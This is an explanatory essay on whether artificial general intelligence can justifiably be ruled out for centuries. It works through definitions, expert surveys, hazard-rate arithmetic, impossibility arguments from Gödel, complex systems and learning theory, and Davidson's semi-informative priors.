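# Can AGI Be Ruled Out for Centuries? Expert Opinion, Low Probabilities and Bostrom's Scenarios

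## What it means to rule out AGI for centuries

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Unlike a program that can beat any person at chess but do nothing else, an AGI could play chess, work on contract law and design experiments, roughly as an able person could with time to learn. Computer scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether and when anyone will build such a system, and in 2026 opinions still vary widely. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites commentators who deny that AGI will ever come, as well as Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, who has speculated that some commercial models are already a kind of AGI.

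Some experts hold a view between these two, that AGI is possible but centuries away. Taken literally, this view requires near-certainty about two hundred years or more of research, most of it by people not yet born, so it is less cautious than it sounds. How certain the speaker must be depends on what they are ruling out and for how long.

### Which machine, and which date

Survey researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead of AGI, but they define it differently. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of experts about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, though they later admitted that they had left "most" vague. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used a much stricter definition in their survey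 of 2,778 researchers, requiring that unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Any machine that meets the second definition also meets the first, so a machine meeting the second cannot be more likely to exist by any given date than one meeting the first. Someone can therefore rule out a machine that does every task while leaving open one that does most jobs, but not the reverse.

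Wording can change forecasts even when the target barely changes. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about the full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This should be close to HLMI, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what causes it. Respondents may picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may forecast when machines will be adopted, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

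Other definitions start from psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems in ten cognitive domains with tests adapted from human psychometrics. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when the paper appeared, scored 57%, and long-term memory storage was among its weakest areas.

Superintelligence is a level above AGI, though people often confuse the two. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, distinguishes the breadth of a system's abilities from their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Musser writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some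 of the older definitions but has not yet arrived by others.

Because AGI is so loosely defined, one person can give opposite answers about whether it exists. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. In an interview described by the trade magazine R&D World, Huang used a modest standard, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Yet he put the odds that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at 0%.

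Dates in AGI forecasts can also refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes society. In the United States, productivity gains across whole sectors appeared two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Anyone who rules out AGI for centuries has to specify which event they mean. The most interesting version of the claim is about the first event, whether a machine able to do the full range of human cognitive work will exist in any laboratory.

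### Four claims that sound alike

Doubts about AGI tend to slide between four claims:

- AGI is not near.
- AGI is more than a century away.
- AGI is several centuries away.
- AGI is impossible.

Each claim entails the ones above it but not the ones below. Putting numbers on belief makes the claims easier to compare. A credence is the probability, between 0 and 1, that a person gives to a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the word for the strength of a belief, as opposed to yes-or-no belief. Here, ruling out an outcome means giving it a credence of 1% or less over a stated period. The 1% threshold is a fairly generous convention.

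The claim that AGI is not near rules out very little. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, objected that the proof did not mean AGI had arrived, because a gifted human had steered the work for months. Even if he is right, his objection is about the present, and someone who accepts it can still expect AGI in 2030.

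The other three claims do rule out AGI over a long period. Someone who firmly claims in 2026 that AGI is more than a century away gives it at most a 1% chance of arriving by 2126. For "several centuries", the date moves to 2226 or later. An outright denial has no end date. At least one expert has distinguished between a delay of centuries and an outright denial. BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site, quotes a respondent to an earlier poll on superintelligence who answered, "Centuries most likely. But not never."

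AGI might never be built because it is impossible in principle, because it is possible but too hard for humans to work out, or because a catastrophe or a lasting ban stops research that would otherwise have succeeded. Surveys mostly exclude the last case. Müller and Bostrom, like Grace and colleagues, told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, so the dates they collected don't reflect how likely the research is to stop.

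An answer of "never" can also be a weaker claim than it looks. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing, and let respondents answer "never" for each. Of 170 respondents, 28 chose "never" for 90%, but they could still have thought HLMI more likely than not. Only two chose it for 10%, and even they could have put the chance above 1%.

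### The arithmetic of a very small chance

The annual hazard of an event is the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call it h, and suppose for simplicity that it stays the same from year to year. The chance of getting through one year without AGI is then 1 − h. The chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − h)^T, so the chance that AGI arrives at some point within T years is

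1 − (1 − h)^T.

To keep this at 1% over 200 years, (1 − h)^200 must equal 0.99, which makes h about 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. The table gives the result for other values.

| Chance in any one year | Within 100 years | Within 200 years | Within 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 87% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |

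An annual chance of 1 in 1,000 adds up to nearly one in five over two centuries, even though it sounds like a dismissal. At a constant annual chance of 1 in 20,000, the average wait for AGI would be 20,000 years, several times the length of recorded history.

In reality, the yearly chance of AGI is not constant, and it might be negligible for decades and then rise as knowledge builds up. But this does not loosen the constraint much. When yearly chances are this small, the total chance is very nearly their sum, so all 200 must still add up to about 1%. If the chance is zero for the first hundred years, it can average only 1 in 10,000 a year over the second hundred. A single decade at 1 in 1,000 a year, perhaps after an unexpected discovery about learning or the brain, would use up the whole 1%, and the chance in every other year would have to be zero.

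Nobody can now foresee the science of many of the years in that sum. A forecast made in 1826 would have had to account for the discovery of electromagnetic induction, the theory of the neuron and the invention of the digital computer. Forecasts over much shorter periods can also fail. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner at which someone asked whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years off. Aaronson advised against being sure of such things any more, and woke the next morning to news of the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week earlier, forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035. Proving one theorem is not AGI, and one result that came sooner than expected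 does not show that the next will too. Still, forecasters were off by about nine years on a sharply defined question only a week before it was settled, and ruling out AGI requires being right about a vaguer question for two hundred years.

A forecast of 50% leaves far more room for error. With a constant hazard, even odds over 200 years correspond to about 1 in 290 each year. Doubling that hazard raises the chance to 75%, and halving it lowers the chance to 29%. A forecaster who made either mistake would still have been right to call the question open. An early arrival doesn't refute such a forecast either. In the autumn of 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI even odds of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem like the Riemann hypothesis, within 27 years. The proof came after three years. Their central guess was poor, but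 they had put half of their probability on the years before 2050, including some on the years before 2027. Someone who had ruled out the same achievement for two centuries would have been wrong. A credence of 1% leaves almost no room for error on the low side and very little on the high side. At twice the hazard, the chance is 2%, and the claim to have ruled AGI out is already false.

"Centuries away" probably misleads most often when a best guess is taken for a near-certainty. The same arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose a researcher's median estimate is 300 years, with a constant hazard. This implies a 21% chance of AGI within one century and a 37% chance within two. To get from such a median to 1%, the researcher must know a good deal more, for instance that AGI depends on a series of discoveries, that each will take many decades, and that nobody can skip one or work on several at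 once. People who say "centuries" in an interview or a survey comment rarely give such reasons, so it is often impossible to tell whether they have ruled AGI out or just expect it late.

A track record can't show whether a credence as low as 1% in AGI by 2226 deserves trust. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 80 in 100 of their 80% predictions come true, and about 1 in 100 of their 1% predictions. Checking this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. No living forecaster has made two-century forecasts about technology that can already be checked, so the 1% figure has to rest on arguments.

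### Unlikely, likely and good

Someone who gives AGI a 5% or 20% chance over the next two hundred years thinks it improbable but has not ruled it out. Bostrom's argument for taking advanced AI seriously does not depend on predicting that it will arrive soon. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) concludes that there is "no warrant for dismissing the possibility" of machines with greater-than-human intelligence within fifty years.

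Readers have often taken such statements to mean more than that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI, tried to correct the impression in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014). A poll of the most-cited living AI scientists had produced median dates of 2024 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. The article said that its author and Bostrom, two of the people best known for worrying about AGI, would both put more of the probability on later years than those scientists did.

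Whether AGI would be good or bad is also a separate question. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a reply to critics of the earlier article, Bostrom declined to say whether machine intelligence would raise or lower the overall risk in the world. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction. Ruling out AGI would not show that AI is safe either, since, as Sarma and colleagues note, systems well short of general intelligence may pose serious risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biology.

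Several kinds of evidence bear on whether anyone can justify such a low credence: theoretical arguments that machines cannot reach human level or will take a very long time to do so, surveys of AI researchers, estimates from forecasting panels and tournaments, and the record of past predictions, including dismissive ones. Bostrom's scenarios instead describe what advanced AI would require and imply, without giving a date.

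## Arguments that human-level AI is impossible or very distant

Ruling out AGI for two centuries would require something close to a proof that no machine can match human thought. Several philosophers and scientists have tried to provide one, while others have argued from the slow pace of engineering.

An impossibility argument can justify a credence of 1% in AGI only if one is almost certain that the argument is sound. Someone who would otherwise give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2226 has to be 98% sure of the argument to lower that estimate to 1%, because the remaining 2% still carries a 50% chance of AGI. If the argument has four independent premises, they must be about 99.5% sure of each. The argument also has to rule out every way of building an AGI, since researchers would have two hundred years to try any method it left open.

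### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply step by step. It is consistent if it cannot prove both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G for any formal system S strong enough for basic arithmetic. G amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S is consistent, G is true but S cannot prove it.

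The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, in 1989, used the theorem to argue that human minds can do something no computer can:

1. A computer that produces mathematical statements by following rules corresponds to some formal system S.
2. If S is consistent, the computer can never prove G.
3. A human mathematician who understands Gödel's construction can see that G is true.
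4. So no computer can match the mathematician.

The problem is in step 3. Gödel's theorem shows only that G is true *if* S is consistent, and a computer can prove that conditional statement too. To assert G itself, the mathematician must also know that S is consistent. This may be easy for a small textbook system, but the argument has to work for any S, including one that captures all of the mathematician's own reasoning, and nobody knows that this reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built arithmetic on axioms from which Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction in 1902. A defender can reply that mathematicians correct their mistakes, so their considered reasoning is consistent even if their first attempts are not. That may be true, but it is a conjecture about human psychology, and 98% confidence in it would be hard to justify.

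Even if the argument were sound, its scope would also be narrow. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) notes that an AI need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he still regards it as a mechanical system, so engineers might one day build a device that uses the same processes. An AGI also would not have to prove its own G. A machine that couldn't do so could still do legal work, run a laboratory or help to settle a famous mathematical problem, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis.

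### Complex systems that resist modelling

A more recent argument starts from the limits of mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, first applied it to conversation. They argued that nobody can model human dialogue mathematically, that nobody can therefore write a program to emulate it, and that an AGI would need to. Jobst Landgrebe is the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. In a 2022 book they extended the argument to human intelligence as a whole, and Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, keep the core of it in a second edition. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) condenses the argument roughly as follows:

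- To build an AGI, engineers must emulate in software the kind of system that produces human intelligence.
- That system is a complex, dynamic one.
- Nobody can model complex systems mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate them.
- Therefore AGI, at least on computers, is impossible.

Complex systems, in the technical sense used here, exchange energy with their surroundings, behave differently in different contexts and keep developing new kinds of behaviour, as weather and economies do. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rest the formal part of the case on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many parallel runs. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by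 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps going loses about 5% a round, since the typical growth factor is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95.

Machine learning fits a model to past examples, and statistical theory guarantees good results on new examples only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations outside that distribution. Excellent performance in training therefore "provides no guarantee as to future performance". This is correct, but the lack of a guarantee is a much weaker claim than impossibility. People also learn from a limited past and face the same changing world without a guarantee, yet they perform well enough to be the standard for AGI.

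Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist at Smith's university, raises two objections to Landgrebe and Smith's premises in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. First, they repeatedly write that no *known* or *existing* mathematics can model the brain, but to show impossibility they also need the premise that no other mathematics ever will, which they do not prove. Second, Rapaport doubts that an AGI needs an accurate model of the brain at all, since human drivers are imperfect and a machine only has to perform within the human range. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, interprets the requirement more leniently, so that a model's predictions only have to be accurate enough to rely on in the context where they are needed. That reading makes the third premise harder to defend, because partial models are often good enough. Landgrebe and Smith (2023),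 in *Why machines do not understand*, themselves compare a machine's emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which is partial but useful.

In the publicity for the first edition, Smith allowed for new mathematics, though he did not expect it. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) quotes him as saying that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution more significant than the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus about 350 years ago. Someone who rules out AGI for two or three centuries is forecasting mathematics over a period almost as long, and has to be about 99% sure that no comparable advance will come.

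Landgrebe and Smith also reject the evidence from AI's test scores. They cite OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software engineering. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests the models had seen them in training. These are good reasons to distrust particular scores, but they don't explain how AI could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis a month after the essay appeared, since no training data contained the proof.

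If sound, Landgrebe and Smith's argument would apply to anything that runs on a computer, since they count a trained neural network as one more mathematical model. But the argument depends on its first premise, that a machine must emulate the human system to match its abilities. Chess programs outplay people without emulating them, and the same might be true of much other cognitive work. It seems unreasonable to be 99.5% sure that it isn't.

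### A proof about learning from human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought may be a form of computation. They argue that building a copy of it by machine learning is nevertheless intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast with the size of the problem that no real engineer could supply them. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they offer a formal proof.

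They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with something a human might do in it. Situations are strings of at most n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set of behaviours that humans might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

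Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the probability it would achieve by choosing behaviours at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which it must beat that. The margin can be very small, provided it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia needs to succeed only with probability δ(n), which can be equally small. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method, present or future, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that these advantages must make her task easier than that of real engineers.

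The proof works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples, each a string of bits paired with one extra bit, and is told that either some short, efficient program predicts the extra bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that working out which case holds is intractable. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could run it on the samples, test the resulting program on fresh samples, and repeat this several times. If the best program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and if none did, one almost certainly would not. The method would therefore solve an intractable problem efficiently, so no such method exists.

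Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They say that current systems may look human-like, but that rigorous tests will keep exposing large errors.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof mistakenly uses D in two different senses. In the informal description, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. The proof shows that no learning method works on all of these distributions, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple functions are not learnable. It does not show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

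Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by applying the argument to other tasks. If the proof worked, the same steps would show that no machine can learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, although neural networks learned to do so in 2012. They would also show that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones. Machines can learn both tasks because the data have structure. Human behaviour also has plenty of structure, since chess players follow the rules of chess and people mostly follow a grammar when they write sentences. A learning method with the right inductive biases, or built-in assumptions, can exploit such regularities even if it would fail on arbitrary data.

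One might try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that really is unlearnable. For example, people can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, and some algorithms, such as those used in cryptography, produce outputs that nobody can predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that the task may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps on the paper. If the data leave out a secret key, prediction is impossible, but this is uninteresting because another person couldn't predict the output either.

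Guerzhoy acknowledges not having proved that learning human behaviour is tractable. The question therefore remains open, but a dismissal would need 98% confidence. Even a repaired proof would show only how difficulty grows with n, not how much computation is needed at the particular n that human situations require. It would also apply only to machines that learn to imitate people from samples of their behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues let Dr. Ingenia use any method, but her goal must be human-likeness. AGI as defined here requires human-level ability, which a machine could acquire by practising tasks and learning from the results, or which its makers could copy from a brain.

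### Brooks and the slow work of engineering

The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes an empirical case, based on decades of building robots, including at a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, and on watching how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a dependable product. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has promised to review every year until 2050. The latest annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), includes a section on what he nearly got wrong and new predictions about large language models and humanoid robots. Later that year, he went through the 2018 list again in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

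Most of Brooks's dates are "no earlier than" dates. He does not expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He labels a robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. His evidence mostly concerns physical tasks. He knows of no robot that can reliably help an elderly person with even one task such as getting out of bed or using the toilet. Waymo's driverless taxis depend on customer agents, remote staff who guide cars through situations the software can't handle, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers left open. Brooks now thinks several of his predictions were too optimistic.

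None of this implies that AGI is centuries away. The list has no date for AGI, and "not before 2050" could mean 2051. Inferring a delay of centuries requires assuming that machines will reach the level of a mouse, then a dog, then a child, and only then an adult. AI has not developed in that order. Language models can write software and help with research mathematics, while robots still struggle with cluttered living rooms. Brooks's evidence therefore bears most directly on machines that must do every job, including physical ones, and on when people can buy them. It is much weaker evidence about when a laboratory will have a system that can do human cognitive work, and eight years of slow progress in robotics provide little evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2150.

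### Chalmers's case for AI within centuries

Chalmers argues the opposite, that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters". He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "before long" as within centuries. Defeaters are disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, although he would have been surprised to see it within three decades. Neither of his two main arguments depends on a particular kind of software.

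The evolutionary argument holds that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can too, before long. Unlike evolution, engineers can plan, borrow ideas and abandon designs that fail. Chalmers acknowledges that an opponent could attribute evolution's success to an extraordinarily complicated history or enormous luck. Luck is the more serious worry, because only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose. They will always find that evolution succeeded on their planet, even if it fails on nearly all others. The timescale is another weak point. Life on Earth took more than three billion years to produce humans, so engineers would have to be about ten million times faster to succeed within centuries. Engineers may well be that fast, but evolution's success doesn't show that they are.

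The argument from evolution is much stronger as a reply to claims of impossibility. Natural selection produced human brains without a mathematical model of them, so intelligence can arise without one. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that such intelligence will not run on a computer. But they describe themselves as strict materialists, so they can hardly deny that some arrangement of matter is intelligent.

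Chalmers's other argument concerns whole brain emulation, a computer model of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. It has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine, before long.
3. An emulation of it would be an AI.

The evidence for premise 1 is that every other organ seems to consist of parts that obey physical laws. Someone could reject the premise by holding that a nonphysical mind steers the brain. Chalmers finds little evidence for that view but doesn't regard the question as settled. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have challenged premise 3, arguing that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone, which is also what matters for AGI as defined here.

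Premise 2 is the weakest. In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith object that an exact simulation would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events and could not predict an open environment. Neither point is decisive. An emulation does not have to be exact, because a person whose particles started in slightly different positions would still be a person. A human life is also only one course of events, and humans cannot predict the world around them either.

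The practical objection to brain emulation is harder to answer. Biologists have mapped the connections among all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, yet Astral Codex Ten noted in 2023 that researchers still could not model the worm's behaviour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Nobody knows how much of the chemistry inside each cell an emulation would have to include, so any prediction that one will exist within two centuries is a guess. Chalmers himself cites AI's many failed optimistic predictions as a reason for caution.

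These doubts are reasons not to be confident that emulation will deliver AGI, but they don't justify near-certainty that it won't. Chalmers also lists artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as possible routes, and allows that there may be others. If these four routes were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need only about a 0.25% chance over two centuries for the chance that at least one succeeds to reach 1%.

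## Why a very low probability is hard to justify

Gaps in the arguments for impossibility matter because ruling out AGI requires a probability as low as 1%. If an argument is probably right and puts the chance of AGI near zero, the overall chance should be small, but it can still easily be 5% or 10%.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An expert who calculates that an event has a one-in-a-billion chance has really calculated its chance on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for rare catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts and accidents at particle colliders. Let X be the event, and let A be the statement that the argument is sound. The rules of probability then give

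P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The expert supplies only P(X | A). To get the probability of the event itself, a reader also has to judge how likely the argument is to contain a serious flaw, and how likely the event would be in that case.

Suppose an argument gives AGI a 0.01% chance of arriving by 2226. A reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and would give AGI a 20% chance without it. Then

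P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.000095 + 0.01 ≈ 0.0101.

The total is about 1%, a hundred times the argument's own figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the argument until it gave one in a million, or zero, would barely change the total. To bring the total down to 0.1%, the reader would have to be more than 99.5% sure that the argument is sound. With a 20% chance of a flaw, which would still be low for most contested philosophical arguments, the total is 4%.

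Model uncertainty is the chance that the argument or model behind a probability is wrong. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) applies this idea to everyday forecasts, such as those about elections. Because the model may be wrong, a person who relies on it should be less confident in a forecast than the model's probability alone would suggest.

Physics provides an extreme case. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that such a number is not robust, because an error in the estimate is far more likely than the disaster. The collider may well be safe, but nobody can be sure enough of the physical reasoning to justify that figure.

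Nobody can measure the chance of a flaw in a single argument, but error rates in science give a rough idea. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. It suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers escape retraction, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. Most of these papers could at least be checked against data, unlike an argument about the next two centuries of AI.

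An argument can be flawed in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. If someone is 99% sure of the theory, 95% sure of the model given the theory, and 99.9% sure of the calculations, they should be about 94% sure of the argument. In the case against AGI, the model is usually the weak part. Critics of Landgrebe and Smith and of van Rooij and colleagues mostly question how the mathematics applies to people or to AGI, rather than the mathematics itself.

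Extra uncertainty can just as well lower a middling probability as raise it. But it should raise a probability as low as 0.01%, because nearly any other estimate would be higher. Likewise, someone who is 99.9% sure that AGI will arrive by 2100 has to allow for a flaw in their argument, and should end up less sure.

A second argument can lower the probability a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a 5% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%, and the total in the example drops from 1% to about 0.06%. But Landgrebe and Smith's argument and the proof by van Rooij and colleagues are not independent. Both rest on the premise that a machine can reach human-level ability only by reproducing how humans think or behave, so both fail if there is another way. If this shared premise accounts for half of each argument's chance of a flaw, the second argument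 only cuts the total from 1% to about 0.5%.

Disagreement among competent people is another reason to lower P(A). *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on how to treat the views of one's peers, distinguishes a person's credence based on their own reading of the evidence from their credence after taking other people's views into account. Someone might find a claim 80% likely on the first basis and 60% likely on the second. A philosopher could find an impossibility proof almost conclusive but, knowing that able critics reject it, be well short of 98% sure of it.

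### What seventy years of failure imply

The example depends heavily on its 20% figure, the chance of AGI if the argument against it fails. One way to estimate this chance is to set aside all theories of intelligence and start from the history of attempts to build AGI. Researchers have been trying since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and by most definitions they have not yet succeeded.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turns this record into a probability. Davidson defines AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He starts from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. If a project has failed n times without success, the rule gives the next attempt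 a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. Counting each year as one attempt, AGI would have a 1-in-72 chance of arriving in the year after seventy failed years.

Laplace's rule gives AGI too high a chance before the first attempt. When n is zero, the chance is one half, so a person who applied the rule in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Yet everyone knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The answer also changes with the unit of time. The ten-year figure is 83% if each attempt lasts two years, and 99% if each lasts a month.

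Davidson therefore replaces the one half with a smaller first-year chance, 1/k. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + k), so the chance of another failure is (n + k − 1)/(n + k). To find the chance of failure in each of the next m years, one multiplies:

(n + k − 1)/(n + k) × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) × … × (n + k + m − 2)/(n + k + m − 1).

Each denominator cancels with the next numerator, which leaves

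(n + k − 1)/(n + k − 1 + m).

With n = 70 and m = 200, this gives the chance that AGI still does not exist in 2226. The table shows the chance that it does exist by then, and how many years someone starting in 1956 would have expected to need for a 50% chance of success.

| First-year chance (1/k) | Even odds, as seen in 1956, within | Chance of AGI from 2026 to 2226 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 74% |
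| 1 in 100 | 99 years | 54% |
| 1 in 300 | 299 years | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 years | 16% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 2,999 years | 6% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 19,999 years | 1% |

Davidson favours a first-year chance of AGI between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300, and thinks anything below 1 in 3,000 would be hard to justify. The main reason is that serious scientific fields have often achieved their central aims. Davidson lists 11 such successes, with a median time of 75 years, and allows for the bias of listing only successes. Davidson also compares AGI with notable mathematical conjectures, which are resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, and with technologies that transformed work and society, which are rarer. Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and says the resulting numbers could reasonably be three or more times higher or lower. Even a first-year chance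 of 1 in 3,000, a third of the bottom of the preferred range, gives about a 6% chance over two centuries.

Past failure lowers these figures only slightly. Someone who began in 1956 with a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 would have given AGI a 17% chance over the following 200 years. After seventy years of failure, they would give it 16% over the next 200. Seventy years of failure should not surprise someone who expected the work to take a thousand. So a sceptic can't justify 1% by pointing to how long AI researchers have been trying. They must already have believed, before anyone had tried, that it would take about 20,000 years to reach even odds of success.

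The results depend somewhat on how much weight each failure gets. In a variant that Davidson also finds plausible, failures get more weight, and with k = 300 the chance of AGI by 2226 falls from 35% to about 28%.

A bigger limitation is that the formula implies AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. Anyone who thinks AGI is unattainable will reject that. Davidson therefore assigns an initial probability to AGI being impossible, 10% in the central case and 20% in the cautious one, and raises it as failures accumulate. With an initial 20% and k = 300, the probability that AGI is impossible reaches about 24% by 2026, and the chance of AGI by 2226 falls to 27%. To lower that chance to 1%, a sceptic would have to be about 97% sure in 2026 that AGI is impossible, and would again need the arguments about Gödel, complex systems and learning to justify that confidence.

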